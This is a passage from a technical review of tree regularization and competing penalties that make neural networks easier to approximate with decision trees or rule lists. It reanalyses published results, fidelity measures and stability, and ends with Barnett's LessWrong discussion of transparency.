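On the speech task, a hybrid with 50 HMM states and 25 GRU units has an AUC of 0.969 without a penalty. At $\lambda=7{,}000$, its AUC is still 0.929 and its APL is 10.1, where the penalized GRU alone is close to chance. On the synthetic task, a hybrid's APL falls from 36.7 to 2.7 and its AUC rises slightly, from 0.949 to 0.956. However, that task suits the hybrid unusually well because an HMM generated the data.

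These APLs leave out the HMM. The tree imitates only the GRU's correction, so an APL of zero means that there is nothing for the tree to imitate. A person would still have to do some work to make the prediction. On the speech data, the hybrid with an APL of zero has an AUC of 0.913. An ordinary HMM with 50 states has a similar AUC, 0.919, and the tree that Wu and colleagues fitted to its predictions had an APL of 63.8. Most of the hybrid's complexity is still in the HMM, which the penalty doesn't measure.

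Wu and colleagues consider the HMM interpretable because a person can inspect each of its states and see what kind of patient it represents. That is reasonable, but simulatability is a different standard. With 50 states, updating the state probabilities takes 2,500 multiplications per time step before the HMM uses the new measurements. If the tree imitates a yes-or-no version of the correction, as it does for other networks, it also gives only the correction's direction, not its size. A nurse using the tree could not work out the final prediction.

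The HIV results for the hybrid are unreliable. For low CD4 counts, five of the seven AUCs for penalized hybrids are identical to the ventilation AUCs for sepsis at the same penalty strengths. The AUC also rises from 0.792 without a penalty to 0.879 at $\lambda=0.5$, which would be a remarkable effect for such a weak penalty. Someone probably copied numbers from one table into the other.

### Images

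Even a small tree is no use to a person if it splits on single pixels. A person who knows that the pixel in row 14, column 9 is darker than some threshold can tell almost nothing about whether the image shows a shoe. For their image experiments in 2021, Wu and colleagues therefore gave the tree different inputs than they gave the network.

They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, each with ten classes. They resized each image to 32 by 32 pixels and divided it into a grid of boxes, first 2 by 2, then 4 by 4, 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and so on. The average brightness of each box became one input to the tree. The four grids up to 16 by 16 give 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 inputs. A question in the tree then has the form "is this part of the image darker than a certain level?", and a person can look at that part. The network still received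 the raw pixels.

The network was small, with hidden layers of 128 units. Wu and colleagues trained it with ten penalty strengths from 0 to 1 and plotted accuracy, the share of test images it classified correctly, against APL. They measured APL with no minimum leaf size, so these trees had to copy the network more closely than the medical trees did.

Strengthening the L1 or L2 penalty had little effect until the network suddenly collapsed to chance accuracy and an APL of zero. The tree penalty produced a range of networks between these extremes. They were about as accurate as the unpenalized network when the penalty was weak, and about as accurate as standalone trees when it was strong. At low to medium APLs, they were more accurate than any of the alternatives, particularly on FashionMNIST.

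A strong penalty reduces accuracy considerably. Wu and colleagues say that the unpenalized network beat the standalone trees by more than 10% on both data sets, so a network that performs like a standalone tree has lost at least that much. They give no table of results for these experiments, so it is hard to say how much accuracy is lost at any particular tree size.

They also drew the boxes that the tree used on ten randomly chosen images from each data set. Stronger penalties left fewer boxes, often on prominent curves or edges. Some boxes were on blank areas, which makes sense because an empty space can distinguish a 7 from a 9. But the pictures only show which regions the tree uses, and the network might be using something else. The smallest boxes in a 16 by 16 grid are only two pixels wide, so questions about them may be hardly more meaningful than questions about individual pixels.

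Wu and colleagues call this a first step. They expect simple boxes won't be enough for richer images, such as the photographs in the ImageNet dataset, and suggest using regions that follow the outlines of objects instead.

### Results from other researchers

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, tried tree regularization on eight data sets and got usable results on three: the parabola problem, Iris (a set of 150 flowers) and a breast cancer data set. On the parabola problem, it was the only penalty they tested that combined high accuracy with a small tree. It also did well on Iris, although a penalty of their own matched it. On the other five data sets, they had trouble getting the APL to fall as they raised the penalty strength. They suspect that the two networks together have so many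 weights that training can go wrong in many ways.

Short training may have contributed to the failure. On a diabetes data set with 768 patients, Schaaf and colleagues' settings allow only about 40 steps of gradient descent, which would give the APL predictor very few examples to learn from. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the method also failed on a mushroom data set, where the settings allowed about 12,000 steps. Schaaf and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so they had less reason to spend weeks tuning this one. Still, the result is poor for a method that is supposed to be robust, and most people who tried it probably wouldn't spend weeks tuning it either.

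Wang and colleagues had more success with their power grid simulations. They tested plain tree regularization and their own version on 500 simulated faults. With a very weak penalty, the GRU classified 97.0% of the cases correctly and its proxy tree 79.3%. Increasing the penalty strength to 1 lowered the GRU's accuracy to 93.1% and raised the tree's to 89.0%. At a strength of 10, both fell to about 80%.

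An ordinary L2 penalty did surprisingly well in the same test. Its best tree was 90.1% accurate, slightly better than any tree from plain tree regularization, but the network trained at that setting was only 87.8% accurate. So the tree penalty's advantage here was a more accurate network. Wang and colleagues don't report APLs for this comparison, so the L2 tree could have been larger.

They also cite an earlier study by Ren, Xu and Zhang, who used tree regularization on a standard model of the New England grid. The network was about 95% accurate and the tree about 90%. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) similarly concludes that penalties of this kind reduce accuracy somewhat because they stop the network from learning arbitrary decision boundaries.

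### Noise, test sets and network size

Wu and colleagues give no error bars for the AUCs in the 2017 tables. They started training from the same initial weights at every penalty strength, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how much the results depend on those weights. Their curves also plot test results for every setting. Picking the best point on such a curve partly selects for luck, so choosing $\lambda$ fairly would require a separate validation set.

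The size of the sepsis test set is also uncertain. Both papers give 7,070 patients for training, 1,769 for validation and 294 for testing, which adds up to 9,133 instead of 11,786. A test set of 2,947 would make the total correct, so the 294 is probably missing a digit. The difference matters for mortality because all of a patient's hours share one outcome, so extra hours add little information. If one patient in six died, an AUC of 0.73 would have a standard error of roughly 0.04 with 294 patients and 0.014 with 2,947. Comparisons between two networks on the same patients are more precise, but with 294 patients many of the differences in the sepsis table would still be too small to trust.

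Wu and colleagues used three random seeds in their later regional experiments, but no independent group appears to have repeated the sepsis, HIV or speech experiments.

All of the networks in these studies are also small, with fewer than a million weights. On the sepsis data, the best plain GRUs had only 25 or 30 units, so larger networks offered little extra accuracy for the penalty to remove. The penalty could reduce accuracy much more on a task where a large network is better than a small one, as the speech results suggest.

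## Can other penalties make a network tree-like?

Other penalties can also make a network tree-like, and most are easier to optimize than tree regularization because they don't need an APL predictor. Some act directly on the network's weights. Others penalize disagreement between the network and a simple model of fixed size. Unlike tree size, this disagreement has a useful gradient.

### Sparse weights that point in different directions

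Schaaf and colleagues liked the aim of tree regularization but thought that training two interdependent networks took too much time and tuning. Their alternative, L1-orthogonal regularization, never fits a tree during training and relies on geometry instead. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and its weights form a vector perpendicular to the line where that sum crosses a threshold. If only one weight is nonzero, the line is parallel to an axis, like a split in a CART tree.

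An L1 penalty encourages such sparse weights, but it doesn't stop many units from splitting on the same variable. Schaaf and colleagues therefore add a second term. If the columns of $W_l$ are the weight vectors of the units in layer $l$, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1\sum_l\lVert W_l\rVert_1+\lambda_{\text{orth}}\sum_l\lVert W_l^{\top}W_l-I\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a matrix's entries and $I$ is the identity matrix. The second term is zero when every weight vector has length one and is at right angles to all the others in its layer. Two units with two inputs show why the penalty needs both terms.

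| Weight vectors | L1 term | Orthogonal term |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 2.8 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Only the first pair, with one axis-aligned split for each variable, does well on both.

The argument is weaker beyond the first layer. A deeper unit that combines just two axis-aligned units can produce a diagonal boundary, and the penalty does not measure how many splits a tree would need to imitate it.

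The method did poorly on the parabola problem, where its small trees came from rather inaccurate networks. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that two features offer too few combinations. Geometry makes this worse, because at most two nonzero vectors in a plane can be at right angles, while the network's first layer has 100 units. The orthogonal term is lowest when 98 units have only zero weights, so a strong penalty pushes most of the layer's weights towards zero.

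On the seven real data sets, L1-orthogonal regularization generally gave a better combination of accuracy and tree size than L1 or orthogonal regularization alone, though its advantage over L1 was sometimes small. To compare fidelity, Schaaf and colleagues picked the smallest tree whose network performed as well as an unpenalized one, then repeated the training on five random splits of the data.

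| Data set | No penalty | L1 | L1-orthogonal | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Iris | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | – |
| Titanic survival | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 | – |
| Hospital readmission | 0.81 | – | 0.92 | – |

Standard deviations are up to 0.02, so the differences in the first three rows are too small to favor either method. The largest gain is on hospital readmission, one of the data sets on which they couldn't get tree regularization to work.

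The difference in training time is much clearer. On the parabola problem, L1-orthogonal regularization took 43 seconds and tree regularization took 47 minutes. On the breast cancer data, they took 6 seconds and nearly 8 minutes. Wu and colleagues had reported that tree regularization takes less than twice as long as an L2 penalty, so Schaaf and colleagues probably refitted the APL predictor much more often.

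The trees can also depend on the network's random starting weights. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks with identical settings and extracted a tree from each. With a fairly strong penalty on the Titanic data, all ten trees made the same prediction for only 70% of test passengers, although each tree matched its own network's predictions for about 98%. With weaker penalties, all ten trees made the same prediction for every test passenger. The pattern was less regular on other data sets.

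Some of the reported APLs look too long. One on the readmission data is 57, although the minimum leaf size of 250 allows at most 240 leaves. A tree with so few leaves would have to be very lopsided to have such long paths, so the suspected mistake of averaging leaf labels may affect these results too.

### Rule lists instead of trees

*Forcing Interpretability for Deep Neural Networks through Rule-based Regularization* (Burkart, Huber and Faller, 2019) replaces the proxy tree with a rule list, a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. The penalty is the total number of conditions in the list. As in tree regularization, a second network estimates this number from the first network's weights.

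*Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz*, Burkart's doctoral thesis (2025), reports mixed results. On a credit data set, the penalty shortened the rule list from 68 conditions to 15 with no loss of accuracy (72%, compared with 70% without the penalty). On breast cancer data, it shortened the list from 20 conditions to 4, but accuracy fell from 94% to 89%. Results varied a lot between runs, and training on the credit data took about six hours, partly because the program fitted a new rule list after every step.

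Burkart, Faller and colleagues (2020), in *Batch-wise Regularization of Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability*, got rid of both the second network and the repeated fitting. Before training, their program searches the data for frequent patterns, which are combinations of feature values that many examples share, such as "female and travelling first class". During training, the penalty compares the network's predictions for examples that share a pattern:

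$$\Omega=\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{F}|N}\sum_{F\in\mathcal{F}}\;\sum_{i,j\in F}|\hat y_i-\hat y_j|.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of patterns, $N$ is the number of examples, and the inner sum runs over all pairs of examples with pattern $F$. The penalty depends directly on the predictions, so gradient descent can reduce it without an estimate from another network. The program fits the rule list only after training. Each rule attaches an answer to a frequent pattern, so one rule can cover every example with that pattern if the network gives them all the same answer.

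For yes-or-no predictions, if a pattern covers $n$ examples and the network predicts yes for a share $p$ of them, the inner sum is $2p(1-p)n^2$. This is $n^2$ times the Gini impurity, which CART uses to choose its splits. CART searches for groups in which the network's predictions are pure, while this penalty keeps the groups fixed and changes the predictions to make each group purer.

The groups overlap, and the broad ones count most because of the factor $n^2$. A pattern such as "female" could cover a third of the passengers, and the penalty pushes the network to give all of them the same answer, even if a good rule would also need their ticket class. When the penalty is strong, the easiest way to satisfy all the patterns is to give everyone the same answer.

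This may have happened on the Wine data. The penalty raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97 and cut the average number of rules used for an example from 10.4 to 6.7. But calling every wine good scores 0.98, so the improvement could come from the network predicting "good" more often. The result on the Gamma telescope data is more convincing. The average number of rules fell from 25.6 to 17.6, fidelity rose from 0.86 to 0.91, and the F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.90.

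On the other five data sets, the average fell by less than three rules or not at all. But Burkart chose the penalty strength that gave the best F1 score, and stronger penalties generally gave shorter lists. Training on the credit data took 26 minutes instead of six hours.

The thesis also compares these networks with the regional tree penalty on the four public data sets that Wu and colleagues used. The rule-list networks had higher F1 scores but longer explanations. On the Bank data, they scored 0.62, compared with 0.20 for the regional tree penalty. Since Burkart's network scored 0.58 with no penalty, most of that gap must come from differences in the networks or their training.

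### Agreeing with a simple model nearby

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, describe training as a cooperative game between the network and a set of simple models, which they call witnesses. Each training input $x_i$ has a neighbourhood $B_i$ of $m_i$ similar inputs, and its witness is the simple model that best matches the network there. The network pays for whatever disagreement remains:

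$$\sum_i\text{loss}\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)+\lambda\sum_i D_i,\qquad\text{where}\quad D_i=\min_{g\in G}\;\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{x\in B_i}d\big(f(x),g(x)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $G$ is the family of allowed witnesses (such as trees up to a certain depth), and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs.

Training alternates between fitting a witness to the network's current predictions in each neighbourhood and holding the witnesses fixed while moving the network's predictions towards theirs. The witnesses can be trees because, once a tree's answers are fixed, the gap between them and the network's outputs changes smoothly with the network's weights.

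The penalty has no effect if the neighbourhoods are too small. A tree of depth $k$ has up to $2^k$ leaves, so it can match any predictions on $2^k$ inputs if its splits can separate them all. Lee and colleagues show that a neighbourhood needs at least $2^k+1$ inputs to guarantee that some networks make predictions no such tree can match. The regional tree penalty has the same problem when each input is its own region.

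Their main experiment used Tox21, a collection of 7,831 molecules with labels for 12 kinds of toxicity. The network received each molecule only as a graph of atoms and bonds, while the trees used inputs a chemist could understand, namely whether the molecule contained particular chemical substructures.

The network's AUC was 0.826 with the penalty and 0.815 without it. Agreement between how the trees and the network ranked the test molecules, measured on a scale similar to AUC, rose from 0.922 to 0.967. A stricter version, which capped the disagreement in every neighbourhood, lowered the network's AUC to 0.744.

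The neighbourhoods were a weak point. About 40% of molecules had neighbourhoods of one or two molecules, which a one-question tree can generally match perfectly. The other neighbourhoods had a median size of 59, for which the rules allowed a tree of depth five. Such a tree can have 32 leaves, with fewer than two molecules per leaf on average, so it may not summarize much. Lee and colleagues' second test is more impressive because they made the trees three levels shallower and agreement was still 0.958, higher than the unpenalized network achieved with full-depth trees.

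Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) use linear models instead of trees in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. Their method, ExpO, samples points around an input, fits a linear model to the network's predictions there and penalizes the mean squared error of the fit. Least squares has an explicit solution, so the gradient can pass through the fitting step. The computation grows with the cube of the number of input features, so they also offer a faster version that varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

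On seven regression data sets, the full version reduced the error of local linear explanations by at least about a quarter, and often by more than half, without making predictions noticeably worse. Plumb and colleagues then tested whether people found the explanations useful. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, using an explanation to guide each change. They needed an average of 8.0 changes with the ExpO network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. Of the 54 participants in the final analysis, 28 found the ExpO explanations more useful, 11 preferred the others and 15 had no preference. This is better evidence of usefulness than a fidelity score. Schaaf and colleagues left such a test to future work.

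A network that suits linear explanations may not suit trees, though. Plumb and colleagues point out that small trees are hard to explain with local linear models because a tree's output stays flat and then jumps at a threshold. Conversely, a tree has to approximate a smooth slope with steps. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) gives an error bound for trees that shrinks like $2^{-d/d_{\text{eff}}}$, where $d$ is tree depth and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of dimensions that matter locally. With five such dimensions, halving the bound takes five more levels, or up to 32 times as many leaves.

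Lee and colleagues illustrate how much the choice of witness family can matter. They fit the same data with two different families of witnesses and got predictors with equal error but clearly different shapes.

### Penalizing size or penalizing disagreement

Tree regularization fits a tree $T_f$ to the network $f$ by a fixed procedure and penalizes its size. A disagreement penalty instead fixes the maximum size $k$ and penalizes the mismatch with the best tree within that limit:

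$$\text{loss}(f)+\lambda\,\text{size}(T_f)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\text{loss}(f)+\lambda\min_{\text{size}(T)\le k}\text{disagreement}(f,T).$$

Lee and colleagues apply the second form in each neighbourhood, and Plumb and colleagues use its linear counterpart. The frequent-pattern penalty is broadly similar because it penalizes departures from a single answer within fixed groups.

The two forms can favour different networks. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and two networks have the same prediction loss. Network A follows a simple rule with four exceptions, and network B follows a slightly longer rule exactly.

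| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers yes for | 51–100, except 60, 70, 80 and 90 | 26–75 |
| Questions in CART's exact tree | 9 | 2 |
| APL of that tree | 3.37 | 1.75 |
| Disagreement with the best one-question tree | 4% | 25% |

A penalty on the APL of the exact tree favours B, while a penalty on disagreement with a one-question tree favours A. With a two-question tree, the disagreement penalty also favours B, because such a tree can reproduce B perfectly while A's disagreement stays at 4%.

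The minimum leaf size can also reverse the first result. If every leaf must hold at least 20 inputs, no tree can isolate A's exceptions. After pruning, A's tree has one question and an APL of 1. B's tree doesn't change, because its smallest leaf holds 25 inputs, so tree regularization now gives A the lower penalty. The four mismatches between A and its tree don't increase the penalty, because the objective has no term for fidelity. Tree regularization specifies how to fit the tree but not how closely the tree must match the network, so training can lower the penalty by confining complicated behaviour to groups too small for a leaf of their own.

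A disagreement penalty makes sense for someone who already knows how large a tree they can use, because it directly reduces the number of cases in which that tree misrepresents the network. A size penalty is more useful when nobody knows how many questions the task needs. Training could also combine the two penalties without another predictor, since the 2017 version of tree regularization already fits a proxy tree after every step and could penalize the network for disagreeing with it.

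### Recent work on policies

Many recent attempts to obtain trees from networks concern policies (rules for choosing actions), and several still fit the tree after training the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) limits each tree to a fixed depth and fits it to 100,000 recorded decisions. Each agent's tree has about 1,800 questions at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Even these earn much lower rewards than the original networks on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, two simulated tasks in which a robot learns to move.

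Making the trees smaller after training can reduce performance further. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that a small tree imitating a complex policy may perform badly because it uses its limited capacity ineffectively. It might use several questions to copy a quirk of the network that hardly affects the reward. A penalty during training could remove such quirks before anyone fits the tree.

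*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) applies a training penalty to a model that already has the shape of a tree. Its policy for maintaining bridges is a tree of soft questions, each of which initially has weights on many features. An L1 penalty shrinks these weights, and the method then turns the soft questions into hard ones. A question with one remaining feature becomes an ordinary decision node. The method removes questions with no remaining features and paths whose conditions contradict each other.

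This penalty acts on the tree's own weights, so it reduces both the number of questions and the number of features in each one without an APL predictor, but it restricts the choice of network. Wu and colleagues describe tree regularization as complementary to such designs because it uses "a soft objective" instead of a fixed structure, and they say it works with any architecture.

*TreePIN²* (2026) converts a fitted decision tree into a network's initial weights. First-layer units represent the tree's questions, later units combine the answers along each path, and the output layer is based on the leaves' predictions. Ordinary training then adjusts all of these weights to reduce prediction error. The network starts out close to a tree, but this loss doesn't penalize it for moving away. A disagreement penalty would be easy to add because the original tree is available before training begins.

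## Does the tree describe what the network computes?

People usually read a proxy tree to learn about the network behind it. At a minimum, the tree should give the same answers as the network on test data. It would be more useful if the two agreed on every possible input, including patients unlike any in the data. The strongest claim is that the network reaches its answers through the same intermediate steps as the tree. Wu and colleagues measured only agreement on test data, and their penalty does little to ensure the other two.

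### Agreement on test data

Wu and colleagues report fidelity on twelve prediction tasks for networks trained with the global penalty. It is lowest, at 0.81, for death in hospital among sepsis patients, and reaches 0.93 for the maximum vasopressor dose and for two HIV outcomes, death and the onset of AIDS. It is 0.85 for speech and 0.88 for the signal-and-noise task. With the regional penalty, fidelity ranges from 0.88 on the Wine data to 0.91 on Adult and averages 0.89 over six data sets.

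Two rules can agree this often with almost nothing in common if both usually give the same answer. On the signal-and-noise task, the three-question tree that seven of the ten strongly penalized networks shared predicts yes for 587 of the 5,000 inputs, all with feature 3 on. Another of the ten networks produced a tree that predicts yes for only 99 inputs, all with feature 3 off. The two trees never predict yes for the same input, but they agree on 4,314 inputs, or 86%, because both predict no for all of those. That agreement is higher than the reported fidelity for speech or hospital mortality.

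A fidelity score therefore needs a baseline. The simplest is a tree with no questions that always gives the network's more common answer. In the published tree for 90-day mortality, the network gives one answer for 94,394 of the 100,852 patient-hours, so this baseline would match it 93.6% of the time. The reported fidelity for that outcome is lower, at 0.88.

This doesn't prove that the real tree did worse than a constant, because the two numbers come from different networks and different patients. The fidelity scores are for GRUs with 50 hidden units on the test set, at penalty strengths that the paper doesn't give. The published trees imitate a GRU with 100 units on the reference set. The smaller network may have divided its answers more evenly, but without knowing the split, we can't tell whether 0.88 is good.

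Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, would solve the problem:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the tree gave each answer as often as it does, but independently of the network. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two signal-and-noise trees that agree on 86% of inputs, kappa is slightly below zero.

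The leaf counts in the published sepsis trees are enough to calculate kappa on the reference set.

| Outcome | Reported test fidelity (50 units) | Constant answer (100 units) | Published tree (100 units) | Kappa of published tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital mortality | 0.81 | 0.650 | 0.976 | 0.95 |
| 90-day mortality | 0.88 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.82 |
| Ventilation | 0.90 | 0.851 | 0.980 | 0.92 |
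| Maximum vasopressor dose | 0.93 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.67 |

The published trees match their network well, and much better than a constant prediction does. But raw agreement is a poor guide to which tree is best, because the vasopressor tree has the highest agreement and the lowest kappa. The network gives its rarer answer for 1,609 patient-hours, and the tree reproduces only 1,024 of them, so a doctor using the tree to identify these cases would miss more than a third.

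CART fitted these trees to the same patient-hours that the last two columns use, which favours the trees. But a tree with at most 13 questions and at least 1,000 patient-hours in each leaf can't overfit much, so most of the gap between 0.98 and the test scores probably comes from the difference in networks. On the signal-and-noise task, the three-question tree matches its network on all 5,000 inputs, so it should very rarely disagree with that network on new sequences from the same process. The reported fidelity of 0.88 therefore almost certainly comes from a network that behaves differently.

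### The cases where they disagree

Wu and colleagues write that a fidelity of 1, or perfect agreement between the tree and the network, is in some sense "undesirable", because they hope the network will use its flexibility on examples that a small tree handles badly. They also point out that anyone can run both models on a given case and take more care when the predictions differ. That is a sensible precaution, but it could be a lot of work. The average sepsis patient has 15 hours of data, so a fidelity of 0.81 means nearly three disagreements per patient for a single outcome.

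The trouble is that the disagreements may be the cases that matter most. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of cases and the network is right in a share $q$ of those, then

$$\text{network's accuracy}-\text{tree's accuracy}=d\,(2q-1).$$

Suppose the tree and the network disagree on 12% of cases and the network is four percentage points more accurate. Then the network is right in two thirds of the disagreements ($q = 2/3$). Its whole advantage comes from cases that the tree gets wrong, so the tree can't explain any of the predictions that justify using the network. A doctor also can't tell from the tree which third of the disagreements the network gets wrong.

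*Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a paper about extracting trees from finished models, argues that any significant bias in a model should carry over to the extracted tree, so people can use the model with some confidence if an expert approves the tree's reasoning. This is reasonable for a bias that affects many cases. But if the network gave dangerous advice for a group of 900 patient-hours, the group would be too small for its own leaf in the sepsis trees, and the disagreement would lower fidelity by less than one percentage point.

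Expert approval can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Wu and colleagues showed the sepsis trees to a clinician, who found it sensible that the ventilation tree used measures of breathing. The hospital mortality tree puzzled the clinician, since it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with organ failure. Wu and colleagues report that this led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

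A simpler explanation is that the figure has its "ON" and "OFF" labels the wrong way round. As printed, the tree predicts survival for everyone over 64 with a blood urea level above 24, a sign of struggling kidneys. It predicts death for most patients under 64 with low urea. Swapping the labels makes both predictions sensible, and it does the same for the other three published sepsis trees. (Something else must be wrong as well, because the network would then predict death in hospital for 65% of patient-hours but death within 90 days for only 6%.)

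As labeled, the ventilation tree predicts ventilation for alert patients and none for less conscious ones. If the clinician saw the same labels, he still approved of the tree's variables. He did notice that the mortality tree looked wrong, and readable trees are meant to let experts catch such problems. But the strange predictions probably came from how the trees were drawn, not from the network.

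### Inputs outside the reference set

Test fidelity covers patients from the same database as the training data. It says little about what happens when the relationships between measurements change.

For example, suppose a network averages two measurements and answers yes if the average is above normal, while its proxy tree asks only whether the first measurement is above normal. If the two measurements are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the network and the tree disagree on a share

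$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

of inputs. At $\rho=0.95$ this is 5%, so the tree has a fidelity of 95% and looks like a good description. If the two measurements are unrelated at another hospital, the disagreement rises to 25%, although neither the network nor the tree has changed. The tree left out a variable that the network was using all along, and the original data gave CART little reason to include it.

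The reference set also leaves most of the input space empty. If we divide each of the 35 sepsis measurements into "high" and "low", there are $2^{35}$ combinations, about 34 billion. The 100,852 patient-hours can cover at most three in a million of them. Most of the rest are medically impossible, but some will come from rare patients, faulty sensors or data-entry errors. The tree still gives an answer for all of them, and it gives the same answer for everyone over 64 with urea above 24, whatever the other 33 measurements are. The network gave the same answer as the tree in all 31,835 such patient-hours in the reference set, but an unusual temperature or blood pressure could still change the network's answer.

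Training adds a further reason for caution, because it works to reduce the APL on these particular inputs. The APL can fall because the network's behaviour becomes simpler everywhere, or because it becomes simpler only at these inputs. Networks tend to treat similar inputs similarly, and the test results rule out the worst kind of overfitting to the reference set, but the network could still behave in complicated ways between the reference inputs.

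A more informative test would be to search each leaf for inputs on which the network disagrees with the tree. For small feedforward networks, verification software can sometimes prove that no such inputs exist. A GRU is harder to check because its output can depend on every earlier input in the sequence.

### Same answers, different steps

Even perfect agreement on every input would not show that the network and the tree work in the same way. The true APL depends only on the network's answers, so two networks with the same answers have the same APL, whatever happens inside them. (The APL predictor does see the weights, but training teaches it to estimate a quantity that ignores how the network produces its answers.)

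Take the three-question tree from the signal-and-noise task, which asks about features 0, 3 and 4 in that order. Two tiny networks, each with one hidden unit, can reproduce it exactly:

- Network P's hidden unit adds features 0 and 3. The network answers yes if this sum minus feature 4 is at least 2.
- Network Q's hidden unit is 1 if feature 3 is on and feature 4 is off, and 0 otherwise. The network answers yes if this unit and feature 0 are both 1.

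Both networks output yes only when features 0 and 3 are on and feature 4 is off, so both have this tree as their proxy and an APL of 1.63. But P's hidden unit equals 2 exactly when an input reaches the tree's third question, while Q combines the features in a different order and has no unit that corresponds to that step.

CART sets the order of the tree's questions, which depends on how common each feature is in the reference set. A feedforward network takes all its inputs at once and doesn't skip any, but a clinician who sees age at the root of a tree may conclude that the network uses age first.

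Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov get closer to the network's internal workings by fitting a tree to only part of it. Their tree uses features the network has already computed and shows which of them lead to a particular class, but a person then has to work out what those features mean.

### What happens to a GRU's memory

The proxy tree takes only the current time step as input, so it is poorly suited to separating two patients with nearly the same readings this hour but different histories. If a GRU uses its memory to give many such pairs different answers, CART will tend to split on irrelevant measurements that happen to differ, until the minimum leaf size stops it. Using memory therefore tends to make the tree larger, so a strong penalty discourages the network from using it, even though memory is what distinguishes a GRU from a simpler model.

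In the signal-and-noise task, the network's yes-or-no answers made no use of the previous time step, even where it would have changed the best answer. Suppose feature 0 is on and features 3 to 6 are all off. Going by this time step alone, the probabilities that Wu and colleagues published imply a 32% chance of a positive label, so the best answer is no. If feature 3 was on and feature 4 was off one step earlier, the chance rises to 76%, and the best answer is yes. About 200 of the 5,000 time steps should fit this description. But the three-question tree answers no whenever feature 3 is off, and the network's answer matched the tree's every time.

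The penalty may not be the only cause. The published tree at $\lambda=1$ also matches its network on all 5,000 inputs, and so does one of the three trees at $\lambda=0.01$, where the penalty has hardly any weight. These GRUs might have made little use of memory even without the penalty. An easy test would be to give a GRU each time step without any history and count how many answers change. Repeating the test with an unpenalized network would show how much of the effect comes from the penalty.

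In the published vasopressor tree for sepsis patients, one leaf contains 91,234 patient-hours, or 90% of the data, and the network makes the same yes-or-no prediction for all of them. For these patient-hours, a patient's history made no difference to the prediction once their current blood chemistry was within the tree's normal range. History could still have changed the predicted risk without moving it across the cut-off.

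### Stability across runs

Wu and colleagues consider it crucial for trust that repeated runs produce similar trees. Three of the signal-and-noise trees differed from the other seven, but they describe these three as similar, with the same splits and features plus some extra branches.

That is accurate for two of them, which add tests of two noise features and change the prediction for only 54 of the 5,000 inputs. The tenth tree tests a noise feature first. It predicts a positive label only if two noise features are on and features 1 and 3 are off. It never tests feature 0, although the label can't be positive unless feature 0 is on. The tree has only four tests, even though its network learned almost nothing useful about the task.

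In 2019, Wu and colleagues were less confident that the global penalty was stable. They wrote that runs from different starting weights "often found different minima" and that this made tree regularization unreliable.

Seven identical trees out of ten is still decent evidence that the data and the penalty together favour one particular function. But it isn't evidence that the seven networks compute that function in the same way. They started training from different random weights, and some could resemble Network P while others resemble Network Q, without any difference in their trees.

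### Can a network be transparent because a tree approximates it?

In a 2019 post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, Barnett used tree regularization to illustrate a general approach to transparency. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* starts with an objection to simulatability, the requirement that a person be able to work through a model's decisions in reasonable time. Under this requirement, no model that performs better than people can count as interpretable. That would exclude a strong game-playing program based on Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by exploring many possible continuations, even though people understand the method very well.

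Barnett therefore distinguishes two standards. "Decision simulatability" means that a person can reproduce each decision. "Theory simulatability" means that a person who has studied the algorithm for a few hours could carry it out with a pen and blank paper, however long it took. A person could do this with tree search but not with a large network, because nobody could remember the weights.

Barnett then suggests choosing an algorithm that people already understand and penalizing a network during training if that algorithm can't approximate it well. Tree regularization does this with decision trees. Barnett does not claim that the resulting networks are simulatable, because a person with the tree can only make an approximate guess about the network.

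One commenter asked how to interpret the network in the 10–15% of cases where the tree disagrees with it, especially if something goes wrong in one of them. Barnett had no direct answer ("I don't have a good response on hand"), but he hoped the penalty would make the network itself easier to inspect, so people might not need the tree to interpret it.

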